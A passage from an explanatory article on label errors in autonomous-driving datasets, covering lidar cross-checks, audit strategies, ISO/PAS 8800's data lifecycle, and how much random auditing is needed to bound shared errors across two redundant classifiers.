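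An independent measurement doesn't depend on the instructions that annotators share, but it can miss the same objects they do. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can reveal a car that an annotator overlooked in a camera image. However, Abbaspour and colleagues note that its measurements are too sparse to detect small objects properly, and many of the cars missing from KITTI's labels are small and distant. Lidar is therefore better for finding oversights near the vehicle than for finding the systematic omission of distant cars.

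Auditors can also search for errors they already suspect. If they suspect that the rule about bicycles is causing label errors, checking a few dozen frames of people pushing bicycles is enough to tell whether they are right. Random checks are for finding types of error that nobody has thought of.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and claims about two channels

Car makers have had specific guidance on datasets since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends ISO 26262 to AI systems. Its clause on data covers a dataset's whole life, from requirements and design through implementation, verification and validation to maintenance, with a separate safety analysis. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee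 an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for a safety argument specific to each project, so a manufacturer has to justify its own limits on label errors.

Abbaspour and colleagues place labelling in the implementation stage. Developers derive requirements for the dataset from properties that include accuracy, correctness, completeness and independence. Repeated safety analyses can reveal deficiencies that call for further requirements. Verification then checks whether the dataset meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in realistic situations.

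Different checks find slips and faulty instructions. If an annotator labels a pedestrian "no pedestrian" by pressing the wrong key, the label violates the specification, so verification can find the error. If the specification itself puts people pushing bicycles under "no pedestrian", those labels pass verification. Only the safety analysis or validation can find that error, and only if the people responsible question the specification.

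"Independence" in this list also means only that no information leaks between datasets, as it would if consecutive video frames ended up in both the training and test sets. Two redundant channels could train on the same faulty labels without violating it.

An engineer who wants to argue that two channels will not fail together because of their labels therefore needs separate evidence for each route:

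| Evidence | Claim it supports about the two channels |
|---|---|
| Separate labelling runs | A random slip in one channel's labels does not carry over to the other's |
| Majority of several independent labels | Slips are rare in both channels' labels, even if the channels share them |
| Loss correction with a verified matrix | Errors at a constant rate within each class do not shift both channels' thresholds |
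| Screening, with a check on rare classes | Both channels have fewer scattered errors to memorise |
| 3,000 random checks by a different rule, without meeting a given error type | That type affects less than 0.1% of labels, with 95% confidence |

Only the last row limits the systematic errors that both channels may have learned, and the limit is rather loose. If an undiscovered error type affects 0.1% of frames and both classifiers always fail on those frames, they fail together on at least one frame in 1,000, however well they do on the rest. To support a claim of one joint failure in 10,000 frames, the auditors would have to check about 30,000 labels on frames that represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
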